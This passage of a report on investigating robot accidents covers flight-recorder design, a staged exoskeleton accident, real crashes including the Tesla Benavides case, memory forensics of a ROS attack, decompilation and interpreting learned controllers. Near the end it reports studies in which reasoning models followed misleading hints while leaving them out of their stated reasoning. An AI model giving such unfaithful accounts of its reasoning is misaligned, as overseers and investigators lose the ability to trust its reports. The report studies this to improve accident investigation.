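- a senior manager
- a paramedic

Appolinaire Etoundi, one of the paper's authors, played the manufacturer's expert. Only Paul's actor knew the whole story in advance. The others knew their own roles and made up their lines.

In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. He accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul goes back to work against his manager's advice and without waiting for a new supervisor. A box then falls on his face and knocks him out. The paramedic can't move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff, and removing it takes some time.

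Two investigators who had not seen the simulated accident inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone, and then read the recorder's data.

| Question | Witnesses | Recorder | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike says yes, Paul says no | No arm movement at the time, but the muscle readings are missing | Undetermined |
| Why did the box fall? | Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding, the manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement | All readings drop to zero | The exoskeleton lost power |
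| Should Paul have been working? | His manager had told him to rest, and no supervisor was present | Nothing | Paul broke the company's safety rules |

The data helped most in explaining why the box fell. The manager's explanation was plausible, and without the recorder it would have been his word against Paul's. The zeros in the data and the paramedic's account of the stiff arm both supported Paul. The investigators reached the right conclusion, since the team had deliberately disconnected the power as part of the scenario.

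The data on the scuffle tended to support Paul's account, but the investigators had little confidence in it because a fault that day had kept the muscle readings from being recorded. The recorder also took only one reading per second, so a 0.4-second shove had a 60% chance of falling entirely between readings. It covered only the elbows, so a push from the shoulders might have left little trace.

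### What the zeros prove

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that a faulty recorder could also produce zeros. They propose a "heartbeat", a regular entry that confirms the robot is powered and working.

A heartbeat would help, but this recorder received its data by radio, so a dropped Bluetooth connection would also have interrupted the heartbeat. A recorder on the exoskeleton with its own battery could measure the supply voltage directly and show whether the power had failed. The voltage might also help explain why, since it falls gradually when a battery runs down and immediately when a connector breaks. The draft standard has an optional field for battery level, but the exoskeleton's recorder didn't store it.

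The investigators recommended a design that can't freeze under load when the power fails, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They also wanted co-workers to keep a minimum distance and stop-work orders from managers to be binding. The first recommendation applies to emergency stops too, because a button that cut this exoskeleton's motor power would presumably have left Paul's arms just as stiff, whether or not the computer stayed on.

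### What role-play can and cannot show

The two investigators were not experts on exoskeletons, and they found the recorder's muscle and control data hard to understand. They asked for software that could plot the readings or replay them as an animation. They also thought they should have looked at the data before the interviews so they could ask more specific questions. However, they saw a risk that a persuasive but incomplete record would mislead them.

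The exercise can't show how often a recorder would settle a real case. The volunteers weren't injured and had no jobs or legal claims at stake, so they had little reason to lie and no shock to blur their memories. The investigation took a day, while a real one takes weeks or months. The power failure was also easy to find, because it affected every reading at once.

Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a critical role, but the exercise also had no comparison group that investigated the same accident without it. A future exercise could give two teams the same witnesses but give only one of them the recorder's data.

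Carl Macrae, who led the 2024 investigation, was not fully independent. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) set out the project's plan to keep its own researchers off the investigating team, and Macrae co-wrote that plan. He didn't know the scenario in advance, but he already knew the arguments for the recorder.

### How a recorder can erase an accident

The draft standard fixes the number of records a recorder can hold. Once the storage is full, each new record replaces the oldest. This works well if recording ends soon after an accident. If an emergency stop leaves the computer on, the recorder may keep storing pictures of a motionless room until it has overwritten the records of the accident.

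Take a recorder with 64 gigabytes of storage that receives 20 megabytes per second, both invented figures. It overwrites everything in

64,000 MB ÷ 20 MB/s = 3,200 seconds

or about 53 minutes. Earlier events disappear sooner. If the scuffle took place 20 minutes before the box fell, its record would be gone 33 minutes after the fall, perhaps before an investigator had arrived.

The time depends heavily on how much detail the recorder stores.

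| What the recorder stores | Data per second | Time until it overwrites 64 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 12 readings a second, as on the exoskeleton | About 100 bytes (assumed) | 20 years |
| The draft standard's example, with a 307 kB image every 10 seconds | About 61 kB | 12 days |
| The invented robot | 20 MB | 53 minutes |
| A self-driving car that stores all its sensor data | 1 GB | 64 seconds |

The figure for the car comes from a report that Winfield and Jirotka cite in a note to their 2017 paper. Recorders that keep enough detail to explain a fast accident are therefore the most likely to erase their record of it. Switching off the whole robot would prevent the erasure but would also wipe the computer's volatile memory.

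### Locking the record with the stop signal

A better remedy is for the emergency stop button to signal the recorder as well as cut motor power. The recorder would continue for a minute or so to capture what the robot did after the stop, then protect the last ten minutes and keep recording in the remaining space. The draft standard has no command for this, but adding one would be simple, and data would still flow only towards the recorder.

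Each protected record covers ten minutes and, at 20 megabytes per second, takes up 12 gigabytes. The invented recorder can therefore hold five of them, with space left for just over three minutes of data. Researchers who use the stop as a pause button, as the PR2's users do, could fill it in an afternoon. The recorder should then warn them and keep the protected records until somebody has copied them.

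The stop signal also can't be the only trigger for locking the record, because some accidents happen without anyone pressing the button, as in the exoskeleton exercise. A sudden loss of power, a fall or a hard impact should lock it too. People also need to be able to lock the record by hand for near misses they recognise only later.

### Three real accidents

The staged accident was simple, but recorded data has also helped explain a real one. On 4 June 2019, an uncrewed test aircraft from Aurora Flight Sciences fell onto a runway in Virginia when its eight lift motors went to idle in the air. Nobody was hurt. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the recorded data showed that the autopilot had switched to its "ground" mode. It was designed to do so when the landing gear's switches closed or when it detected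 the jolt of a landing. Vibration in the airframe had briefly exceeded the threshold for a jolt.

In this accident, software shut down the motors while the computer kept running. A record of motor speeds alone would have shown that the motors went to idle, but not why. The aircraft also had a radar altimeter, but the landing software did not use it to check whether the aircraft had reached the ground.

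Two Amazon delivery drones failed in a similar way in December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the drones cut power to their propellers at heights of 66 and 56 metres, four minutes apart. According to NTSB documents, faulty readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor, had made the software register a landing.

The third case shows what can happen to the data after an accident. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot driver assistance killed a woman in Florida and badly injured her boyfriend. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. Tesla said for years that it didn't have the data. In 2024, a hacker working for the victims' side found the snapshot in a copy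 of the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla later said the data had been on its servers all along. A judge found insufficient evidence that the company had deliberately withheld it.

The hacker had refused to switch the Autopilot computer back on. An engineer who testified for the victims explained that starting it launches automatic processes, including software updates, that could have destroyed the snapshot. After a robot's computer loses power, it is therefore safer to copy its storage without starting it.

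The snapshot established what the car had detected, including a pedestrian about 35 metres ahead, but the lawyers still disagreed about who was to blame. Tesla's lawyer argued that the snapshot proved the driver had time to react, while the victims' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him. The jury held Tesla 33% responsible.

In both 2019 cases, the manufacturer controlled important data. NTSB investigators had to rely on Aurora's cooperation to get its data. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that people trust a flight recorder because someone other than the aircraft's operator seals it and an independent investigator opens it. An agent's own log lacks that independence, like a logbook written by the crew. A robot recorder would have the same weakness if its maker held the only key.

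### How much a live computer adds

The case for leaving the computer on is weaker if a protected recorder already holds the data, because a running computer mostly holds current measurements. A humanoid that updates its measurements 200 times a second replaces them 12,000 times in the first minute after a stop. An engineer who connects a minute later finds the current joint angles but not those from the accident, unless the software also kept a history.

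The live computer is more useful for things that change slowly, such as the loaded program, its settings, the map of the room and commands still waiting to run. A recorder could store these too, but only if its designers had thought to include them. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) identifies choosing what to collect as the difficult part of designing an ethical black box. If something nobody chose to log caused an accident, the investigator may find it only by copying the computer's volatile memory.

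The record alone doesn't show why the exoskeleton's muscle readings are missing. The sensors may have failed, or only their connection to the recorder may have. If the computer had still been running, an engineer could have checked the sensors directly.

The recorder and the computer cannot provide data on events the robot did not sense. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's recorder has no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it, but it shows that the robot had lost its connection to the home's sensors and had repeatedly asked aloud for help.

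Choosing which data to record is harder for robots run by learned models. A neural network makes its decisions through internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, so a maker can't easily attach the kind of worded reason that the draft standard suggests. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes small models that use these activations to estimate how far a robot has got with its task and help predict whether it will succeed. The activations therefore contain information an investigator would want, but a recorder built to the draft standard would not store them.

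Storing them all would take too much space. Suppose a network has 18 layers, each with 2,000 numbers for each of 800 pieces of input, and each number takes 2 bytes. One decision then produces

18 × 2,000 × 800 × 2 bytes ≈ 58 MB

At ten decisions a second, 64 gigabytes would fill up in less than two minutes. Keeping the computer running doesn't preserve earlier activations either, because each decision normally overwrites those of the one before.

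The recorder needs less storage if it saves what went into the network and engineers recompute the rest later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need the complete inputs to a model, along with its reasoning traces, planned actions and outputs. Engineers can rerun a decision and examine the activations if they have the complete inputs, an exact copy of the network and any random numbers it used. Differences between processors may change the result slightly, so engineers should check that the repeated decision matches the recorded one.

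Inputs and outputs can help explain a failure even without the activations. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) describes a simpler, transparent model that imitates a learned robot controller and helps identify which sensor gave it misleading data. The tests covered only one controller in simulation, and the method does not show how the original network works internally. It could still have helped with an accident like the Amazon crashes, where investigators needed to find a faulty sensor.

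If a robot's recorder stores complete inputs and locks them after a stop, keeping the computer running therefore mainly adds unsaved data and states that nobody thought to log. It could add far more when the recorder is like the exoskeleton's, which kept 12 numbers a second and lost some of them.

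## Reading the memory and code of a robot that is still running

If a robot's recorder missed something, an investigator may still find it in the robot's computer. The computer loses some of its data when the power goes off, and the rest stays in storage for years. Keeping the computer on helps only if the missing information is in the data that would be lost.

### What a power cut destroys

| Disappears with the power | Stays in storage |
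|---|---|
| Running programs and their current values | Program files |
| Open network connections | Saved network settings |
| Messages between programs, and log entries not yet saved | Logs already on the disk |
| Keys that the computer is using to read encrypted data | The encrypted data |
| A learned controller's latest activations | Its weights |

The encryption keys can matter more than anything else in the left column. While a computer with an encrypted disk is running, it holds the key in memory and can read its own files. After a power cut, the disk is intact, but an investigator can't read it without the password.

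Losing power can also erase files. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) points out that a growing number of robot components run versions of Linux with file systems that exist only in memory. Copying such a component's memory may be the only way to find out which files an intruder opened.

Digital forensics has a simple rule for this situation. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, tell investigators to "proceed from the volatile to the less volatile". Infosec Institute's *Security+: Basic forensic procedures* gives the order that follows from those guidelines:

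1. the processor's registers and cache
2. memory, the list of running processes and the network tables
3. temporary files
4. the disk
5. logs on other machines

Many robots have two or more computers. Brezinski and Killalea suggest that a team in a hurry examine several devices at once but go through each one step by step.

The order is only a default, because how soon data will disappear doesn't always depend on where it is stored. If a program is about to overwrite a log on the disk, reading the log is more urgent than reading a part of memory that will stay the same for an hour.

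### A memory copy that exposed an attack

The 2018 study applied these methods to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used free framework for robot software. A ROS robot runs many small programs called nodes, which exchange messages. In the original ROS, a central program called the master kept a list of the nodes, and anyone on the robot's internal network could change that list without a password.

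Mayoral Vilches and colleagues used a simulated robot with one node that published messages and another that received them. They ran an attack tool that made the master remove the publisher from its list. The master then notified the receiver that the publisher was gone. The publisher's process kept running, so a list of running processes looked normal even though the robot no longer worked properly.

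They describe four ways to copy the memory of a Linux computer.

| Method | What it copies | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| /dev/mem, a built-in interface | Physical memory | Reaches only the first 896 megabytes, and most Linux versions restrict it |
| ptrace, a debugging interface | The memory of running programs | Misses everything else |
| /dev/fmem | All physical memory | Someone must first load a driver into the kernel, the core of the operating system |
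| LiME | All physical memory | Also needs a kernel driver, but copies more accurately because it works inside the kernel |

They chose LiME and copied the memory once before the attack and once after it. To analyse the copies, they wrote an extension for Volatility, a free forensics toolkit. It finds the processes that use ROS libraries and checks their network connections. If a node is still waiting for new connections on a port where another program has already closed one, the extension marks the node as unregistered. The extension listed the publisher as normal in the first copy and as unregistered in the second.

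Another Volatility tool recovered the typed commands and their times. The attack command appeared at 18:09:46, so the investigators could see what had removed the publisher. The list also included their own capture commands.

The team worked under almost ideal conditions. They started the second copy four seconds after the attack, knew what to look for, and had typed the attack command on the machine they were examining. An attacker on another computer would not have left that command in the robot's command history. The team noted in a code comment that they had validated the connection test only in a simple scenario, and a receiver that closed for a reason unrelated to an attack might leave the same pattern. Volatility also supported Linux kernels only up to version 3.6, released in 2012.

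### ROS 2 and a commercial humanoid

ROS 2, the successor to ROS, has no central master, so the 2018 attack doesn't work on it in the same form. Its security extension adds certificates, access control and encryption. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that these protect messages only once they enter the communication system, so a properly signed message can still contain a false sensor reading. Encryption also makes the memory of a running robot more useful to an investigator, because recorded network traffic is unreadable without keys that the running nodes hold.

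*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) examines a Unitree G1, the humanoid from the Siemens cell, using both the robot's stored files and observations of the running system. Mayoral-Vilches, who was also lead author of the 2018 study, works for the robot security company Alias Robotics. He withheld how he gained access.

The stored files showed how the software was organised. The program that starts and supervises the others still contained 12,847 names from its source code, which helped him reconstruct its structure. On the running system, he could also see that the main motion controller was using about one and a half processor cores, the voice program held 1.15 gigabytes of memory, and three programs had open connections to outside servers.

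Unitree encrypts the G1 robot's settings files in two layers. Mayoral-Vilches found the key to one layer, which is the same on every G1, in less than 0.02 seconds. The other layer depends on identifiers in the individual robot's hardware, and he could not fully break it by studying the files. But the robot's software has to decrypt the settings to use them, so a copy of the memory taken while the computer is running might contain them in readable form.

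The G1 also makes that copy harder to get. As a defence, a program in its software attaches the debugging interface to itself. Linux allows only one debugger per process, so this normally blocks the ptrace method. The robot runs version 5.10 of the Linux kernel, which is much newer than the versions the 2018 tools supported. It also sets up passwords again at every start, so an engineer who has managed to log in has good reason not to restart it.

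### Turning machine code back into source

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code that the processor runs. Decompilation, a form of reverse engineering, translates machine code back into source code. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which recovers how a system was designed, from forensics, which recovers what happened.

*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decompilers that use language models, also describes how a traditional decompiler works. The decompiler translates machine code into simpler intermediate instructions, traces how data and control move through them, and produces text that resembles the programming language C. It can't recover the exact source code, because many different source programs compile to the same machine code. The compiler discards most variable names and data structures, and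 it may rearrange the program to make it faster.

Suppose a programmer wrote this line:

`if (distance_mm < stop_limit_mm) stop_motors();`

A decompiler might return this:

`if (param_1 < DAT_0040a010) FUN_00401b20();`

The comparison is intact, but nothing shows that it concerns a distance or that the function stops the motors. An engineer would have to work that out from the rest of the program. If the program loads the limit from a settings file, the recovered line doesn't contain its value either. A copy of the memory would show whether the limit was, for example, 500 millimetres or 50.

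Decompilation usually needs only the program file, which survives a power cut. An engineer can copy the file and decompile it later on another computer. Keeping the robot's computer running helps if the program exists only in memory, if its file is encrypted, or if someone has changed the program since it started.

Language models now produce much more readable results, with sensible names and tidy structure. Kohli and colleagues tested such tools on 45,000 samples. The tools did worse on Thumb-2, a compact instruction set common in small embedded processors, and on programs that the compiler had heavily optimised. They did much worse on languages other than C. These weaknesses limit the tools' usefulness for robots, whose motor drives and sensor boards often use small embedded processors.

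Readable code can also be wrong. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, recompiled the recovered code and ran it on the same inputs as the original. On functions from real software libraries, the best language model for improving the output of Ghidra, a traditional decompiler, raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90% but lowered the share that behaved like the original from 74% to 62%.

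In one example, two language-model decompilers each recovered a version of a function that passed all ten supplied tests, but on 100 new inputs one version gave 30 wrong answers and the other gave 34. The versions from traditional decompilers got all 100 right. Among functions with known security flaws, up to a tenth of the recovered versions no longer crashed where the original did.

That last result is a problem for accident investigators, because the recovered code may lack the fault that caused the accident. Traditional decompilers leave visible placeholders where they can't resolve something, while a language model may invent code to fill the gap. An investigator can use the readable version as a guide but should check every important conclusion against the machine code or by running the original program.

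### Controllers whose behaviour is in their weights

Decompilation reveals little about a learned controller. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it can be identical for a robot that hands over a cup gently and one that throws it. The difference is in the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, has about 3 billion of them. At 2 bytes each, they take up

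3 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 6 GB

An investigator can copy all 6 gigabytes of the model's weights from storage without error and still not know why the robot moved its arm. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) contrasts this difficulty with traditional robotics, where engineers can inspect the equations that control the movement.

Experiments on the network can reveal more. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then wrote them into the network while it processed a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated attempts, the robot followed the path of the first task. In tests with a real arm, they moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres after recording the activations. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts and closed its gripper on empty air or on the wrong block.

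This suggests that the controller had tied the task to fixed coordinates. A finding like this could explain why a robot reached for where an object used to be. The result doesn't hold for every model, since the same intervention redirected another controller, SmolVLA, only 52.1% of the time.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to explain individual failures. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They name a feature, for example "gripper closing next", if it is active almost only when that description is true. The feature keeps its name only if it also passes this test on attempts that were not used to choose it.

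If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a video can't show whether the controller got the bowl's position wrong or triggered the closing too early. The method attributes the error to early triggering if the feature for closing is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not.

The method detects failures better than it explains them. With the controller π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. With another controller, OpenVLA, it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. On a real robot putting a pot and its lid on a stove, it named the right type in 3 of the 8 failures that Ahmed and colleagues could score. They attribute the errors in simulation to a list of concepts that covers too few stages of the task. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives a more basic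 reason for caution: a controller can succeed at a task without forming cleanly separated concepts.

Stopping the robot quickly also leaves less data about the failure. In the real-robot tests, the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the recorded frames showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% in the OpenVLA simulations. A method that works on long simulated failures may therefore do worse on the short recordings from real accidents, though this does not justify delaying an emergency stop to collect better data.

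All of this can be done after the robot is switched off, as long as its recorder saved the activations or the inputs needed to recompute them.

### What a live inspection costs

A running computer changes while someone copies it. The G1's voice program used 14.2% of the memory, which implies about 8 gigabytes in total. Over a cable that carries 100 megabytes per second, copying that much takes

8,000 MB ÷ 100 MB/s = 80 seconds

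A controller that updates 200 times a second goes through 16,000 updates while an 80-second memory copy is made. The copy may therefore contain a joint angle from the beginning of that period and a motor command from the end, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that one caused the other.

The capture tool also leaves traces. LiME loads a driver into the memory it is about to copy. In the 2018 study, it wrote the copy to the examined computer's own disk, which was harmless in a simulation. On a real robot, 8 gigabytes of new data could overwrite deleted files that an investigator might have recovered. Sending the copy to another machine avoids most of this. Investigators should also write down every command they type, so nobody later mistakes their work for an intruder's.

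Then there is the battery. Take an invented robot with a 400 watt-hour battery that is half full when someone presses the emergency stop. Its computers, sensors and radio draw 60 watts, and 90% of the battery's energy reaches them. They can run for

200 Wh × 0.9 ÷ 60 W = 3 hours

The 80-second copy uses less than 1% of the remaining charge, but the battery may run out before a specialist arrives from another city. If the motors also have to keep the robot standing and draw another 240 watts, the battery lasts 36 minutes instead of three hours. Connecting external power is the best solution if the robot allows it. Switching off cameras to save energy is a worse option, because the programs that use them may fill the logs with errors.

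### Copying, suspending or shutting down

An investigator who can't keep the computer running indefinitely has three main options.

| Option | Effect on memory | Effect on storage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live copy | Captures it while it changes | Little, if the copy goes to another machine | Different parts come from different moments |
| Suspension to disk | Saves nearly all of it from a single moment | The saved memory may overwrite older data | Someone must have set it up in advance |
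| Clean shutdown | Erases it | Programs save their files but may delete temporary ones | Running programs and keys disappear |

Suspension to disk, called hibernation on laptops, seems to be the best compromise. The operating system freezes the programs, writes the memory to storage and turns the power off. But many robot computers have no storage set aside for this, and network connections usually lapse while the computer is off. Suspension also freezes the program that keeps a standing humanoid balanced. When the computer restarts, the programs continue where they stopped and send any movement commands that were pending, so the motors must stay disconnected.

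A live copy is usually the best first step, because the investigator can still shut the computer down cleanly or cut its power afterward. A clean shutdown makes sense if the programs still have logs to save. If the investigator suspects that a program will delete or overwrite evidence, cutting the computer's power is safer.

### The snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

The court case over the 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida shows how a running computer can both create evidence and endanger it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer creates a collision snapshot after a crash by gathering the relevant data into one file, which it compresses and sends to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the file and spreads the contents across its servers. The company can use the data to make a video of what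 the car detected and planned.

Electrek (2025), a news site sharply critical of Tesla's conduct, reconstructed the timing from the trial transcript. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had assembled the snapshot, uploaded it and deleted its own copy. The computer could not have assembled the file if it had lost power on impact, but if it had lost power between the upload and the deletion, an investigator could have found the snapshot on the computer as an ordinary file.

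Deleting the file removed the link to it, but the data would stay on the chip until something overwrote it. The data was nearly overwritten two months later, when a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, the technician testified that he never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla later withdrew that testimony because records showed that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

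Tesla searched its servers for the snapshot using two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. The company told the court that it found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the file. On 30 October 2024, both sides jointly inspected the computers. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot, five and a half years after the crash. Judge Beth Bloom called Tesla's failure to find it negligent and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and testing the data.

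The recovered data turned a dispute about what the car had detected into one about seconds. Carrier Management (2026) gives the car's speed as about 62 miles per hour, or 28 metres per second. At that speed, the distances in the evidence correspond to these times before impact:

| What the car detected | Distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Parked SUV, by radar, according to the plaintiffs | More than 107 metres | At least 3.8 seconds |
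| A vehicle, in the reconstructed video | About 52 metres | 1.9 seconds |
| A pedestrian, in the same video | About 35 metres | 1.3 seconds |

An attentive driver or a car could have started braking in 3.8 seconds. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the August 2025 verdict required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

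Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw it out or reduce the punitive damages, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported.

The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today. Outside investigators of a newer crash might therefore have to rely on Tesla's copy.

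## Questioning a robot whose motors are off

When a robot's computer stays on after an emergency stop, people can ask it what happened. They can type a command that returns a fault code, run a program that traces a decision, or ask aloud if a language model directs the robot. People call all of this questioning, but the answers come from very different processes.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | When to trust it |
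|---|---|---|
| "Which motor has a fault?" | A measurement or a stored code | If the sensor works and the maker has documented the code |
| "Which rule made the arm stop?" | A program that traces the decision through recorded values | If the records are complete and the traced rules are the ones that ran |
| "Why did you let go of the cup?" | A language model, which writes a new text | If logs or repeated runs confirm it |

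### Status and fault codes

A status query is the simplest question, but the stop can complicate the answer. Cutting motor power may itself make the computer report low voltage and missing servos, and these new faults can make the important one hard to find. An engineer should sort the faults by time and start with the last one recorded before someone pressed the button.

Language models can help here, because people can easily check the answers. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes an assistant for robots that run the Robot Operating System. Its developers deliberately introduced errors, including crashed programs and broken communication, and the assistant identified the right one every time, while another assistant, ROSA, did so 29% of the time. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), several models answered questions about how the programs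 in three robot systems were connected, and 97.9% of the answers were correct. Of the 300 wrong answers, 297 were to one category of yes-or-no question, which an engineer can settle by listing the connections on the running robot.

### Tracing a decision through the records

If a robot follows explicit rules, a program can work backwards from an action to the rule and the observation behind it. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) describes a robot that was asked why it had not picked up a white block at the start. It answered that it had observed a green can on top of the block. The program had found the rule that prevented the action and matched it to the recorded observation. This method can fail when a rule is missing. The robot couldn't correctly explain a later belief about the same objects until it had learned a rule about the effect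 of its own action.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, built a more general system. It explains robots controlled by behaviour trees, which check conditions and choose actions in a fixed order. It works as follows:

1. While the robot works, it saves snapshots of the tree and of the values the tree uses.
2. A program turns the tree into a causal model, a diagram of which values and decisions affect which others.
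3. Someone asks why the robot did one thing rather than another.
4. The program changes earlier values in the model, recalculates everything that depends on them, and keeps the changes that would have led to the other action.

In one example, a robot leads a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. According to the system's explanation, the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. An investigator can look up the frustration level in the records and test whether the robot does repeat the sequence at those lower levels.

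To measure accuracy, Love and colleagues ran a simulated robot twice, changing one starting value in the second run so that they knew the true cause of any difference in behaviour. They asked the system to explain the first difference. Behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons using randomly generated trees, and the system found the cause every time. It also found the cause in all 196 memory exercises that differed, in about half a second on average. They then gave two language models the same records and a full description of the tree.

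| Method | Memory exercises explained | True cause among the reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 196 | 100% |
| Phi-4, one reason | 190 | 6% |
| Phi-4, several reasons | 195 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, one reason | 195 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 179 | 53% |

Phi-4 often cited values that didn't exist. When asked for one reason, it did so in 188 of its 190 explanations.

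The comparison is less one-sided than it looks in the table. The causal system succeeded if the true cause appeared anywhere in its list, which averaged nearly 10 explanations and had as many as 37. A model that could give only one reason had a much harder task. Both language models were also small enough to run on a single desktop computer, and stronger ones would probably do better.

The perfect score also depends on the simulation. Love and colleagues gave their system a causal model that matched the simulator's rules, and they assumed that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. A real robot has noisy sensors and wheels that slip, and nobody knows all the causes in advance. The result shows that the search works when the causal model is right. That is still a stronger guarantee than a language model provides.

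A robot can also combine the two methods. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules to compare a robot's recorded tasks and decide which were unusual. A language model then only rewrites the result in shorter, clearer sentences. *RAIDER* (2025) instead lets the language model choose which checking tools to run after a failure. It explained 88.83% of the failures correctly. In nearly half of the rest, it had skipped a necessary check, such as whether another object was blocking the one the robot had to pick up.

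### Why a language model's answer may be new

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, based on the text and images in its input. When someone asks why the robot released a cup, the calculation that released it is already over, and the model runs again with the question added. If the model wrote down its reasoning at the time and that text is still in its input, it can use the text to answer. Otherwise it produces an explanation that fits the situation, much as it could for somebody else's robot.

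For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. People have a similar problem. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not match how they had made them.

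Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence because it can influence the action, but it can also leave out factors that affected the action. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the model's reasoning and final answer for words that referred to the hint.

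| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and never mentioned it in an answer, but mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of those cases. A robot's recorder should therefore store the robot's reasoning as well as its speech.

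A keyword search misses paraphrases and counts a passing mention as an admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) instead used a language model to judge the full reasoning in nearly the same set of cases. By that measure, the models acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of cases, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. An investigator who had all the reasoning would still miss the real influence about three times in ten.

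Another approach is to test whether the answer depends on each written step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74 to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. A low figure means that the steps are poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. The reasoning in them may still be correct, since a model may not need any written steps for a task such as judging whether a film review is positive.

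### Tests on models that control vehicles and arms

These experiments used written questions, but models that control machines show a similar gap. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines it as the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) looks for the gap in Alpamayo, a family of models that write a short justification and then plan a car's path.

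Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving scenes to compare a version of the model before and after reinforcement learning. A human annotator judged whether each justification matched the scene. The training often improved the planned path even when the justification stayed the same, got worse or did not match the scene. This suggests that the model learned to drive better without giving better justifications, but the evidence is limited because there was only one annotator and the 200 scenes were divided among several categories. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

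The researchers then trained a new version with a reward for consistent reasoning. On edited images of rare situations, it responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. So makers can improve the connection between reasons and actions, at least in driving.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a test for robot arms that interrupts the model's reasoning, so that it has to produce an action after writing none, some or all of its steps. If leaving out the later steps barely changes the action, they had little influence on it. With no written reasoning, the action stayed relatively close to the one produced after full reasoning, probably because the model was developed from one that acted without reasoning.

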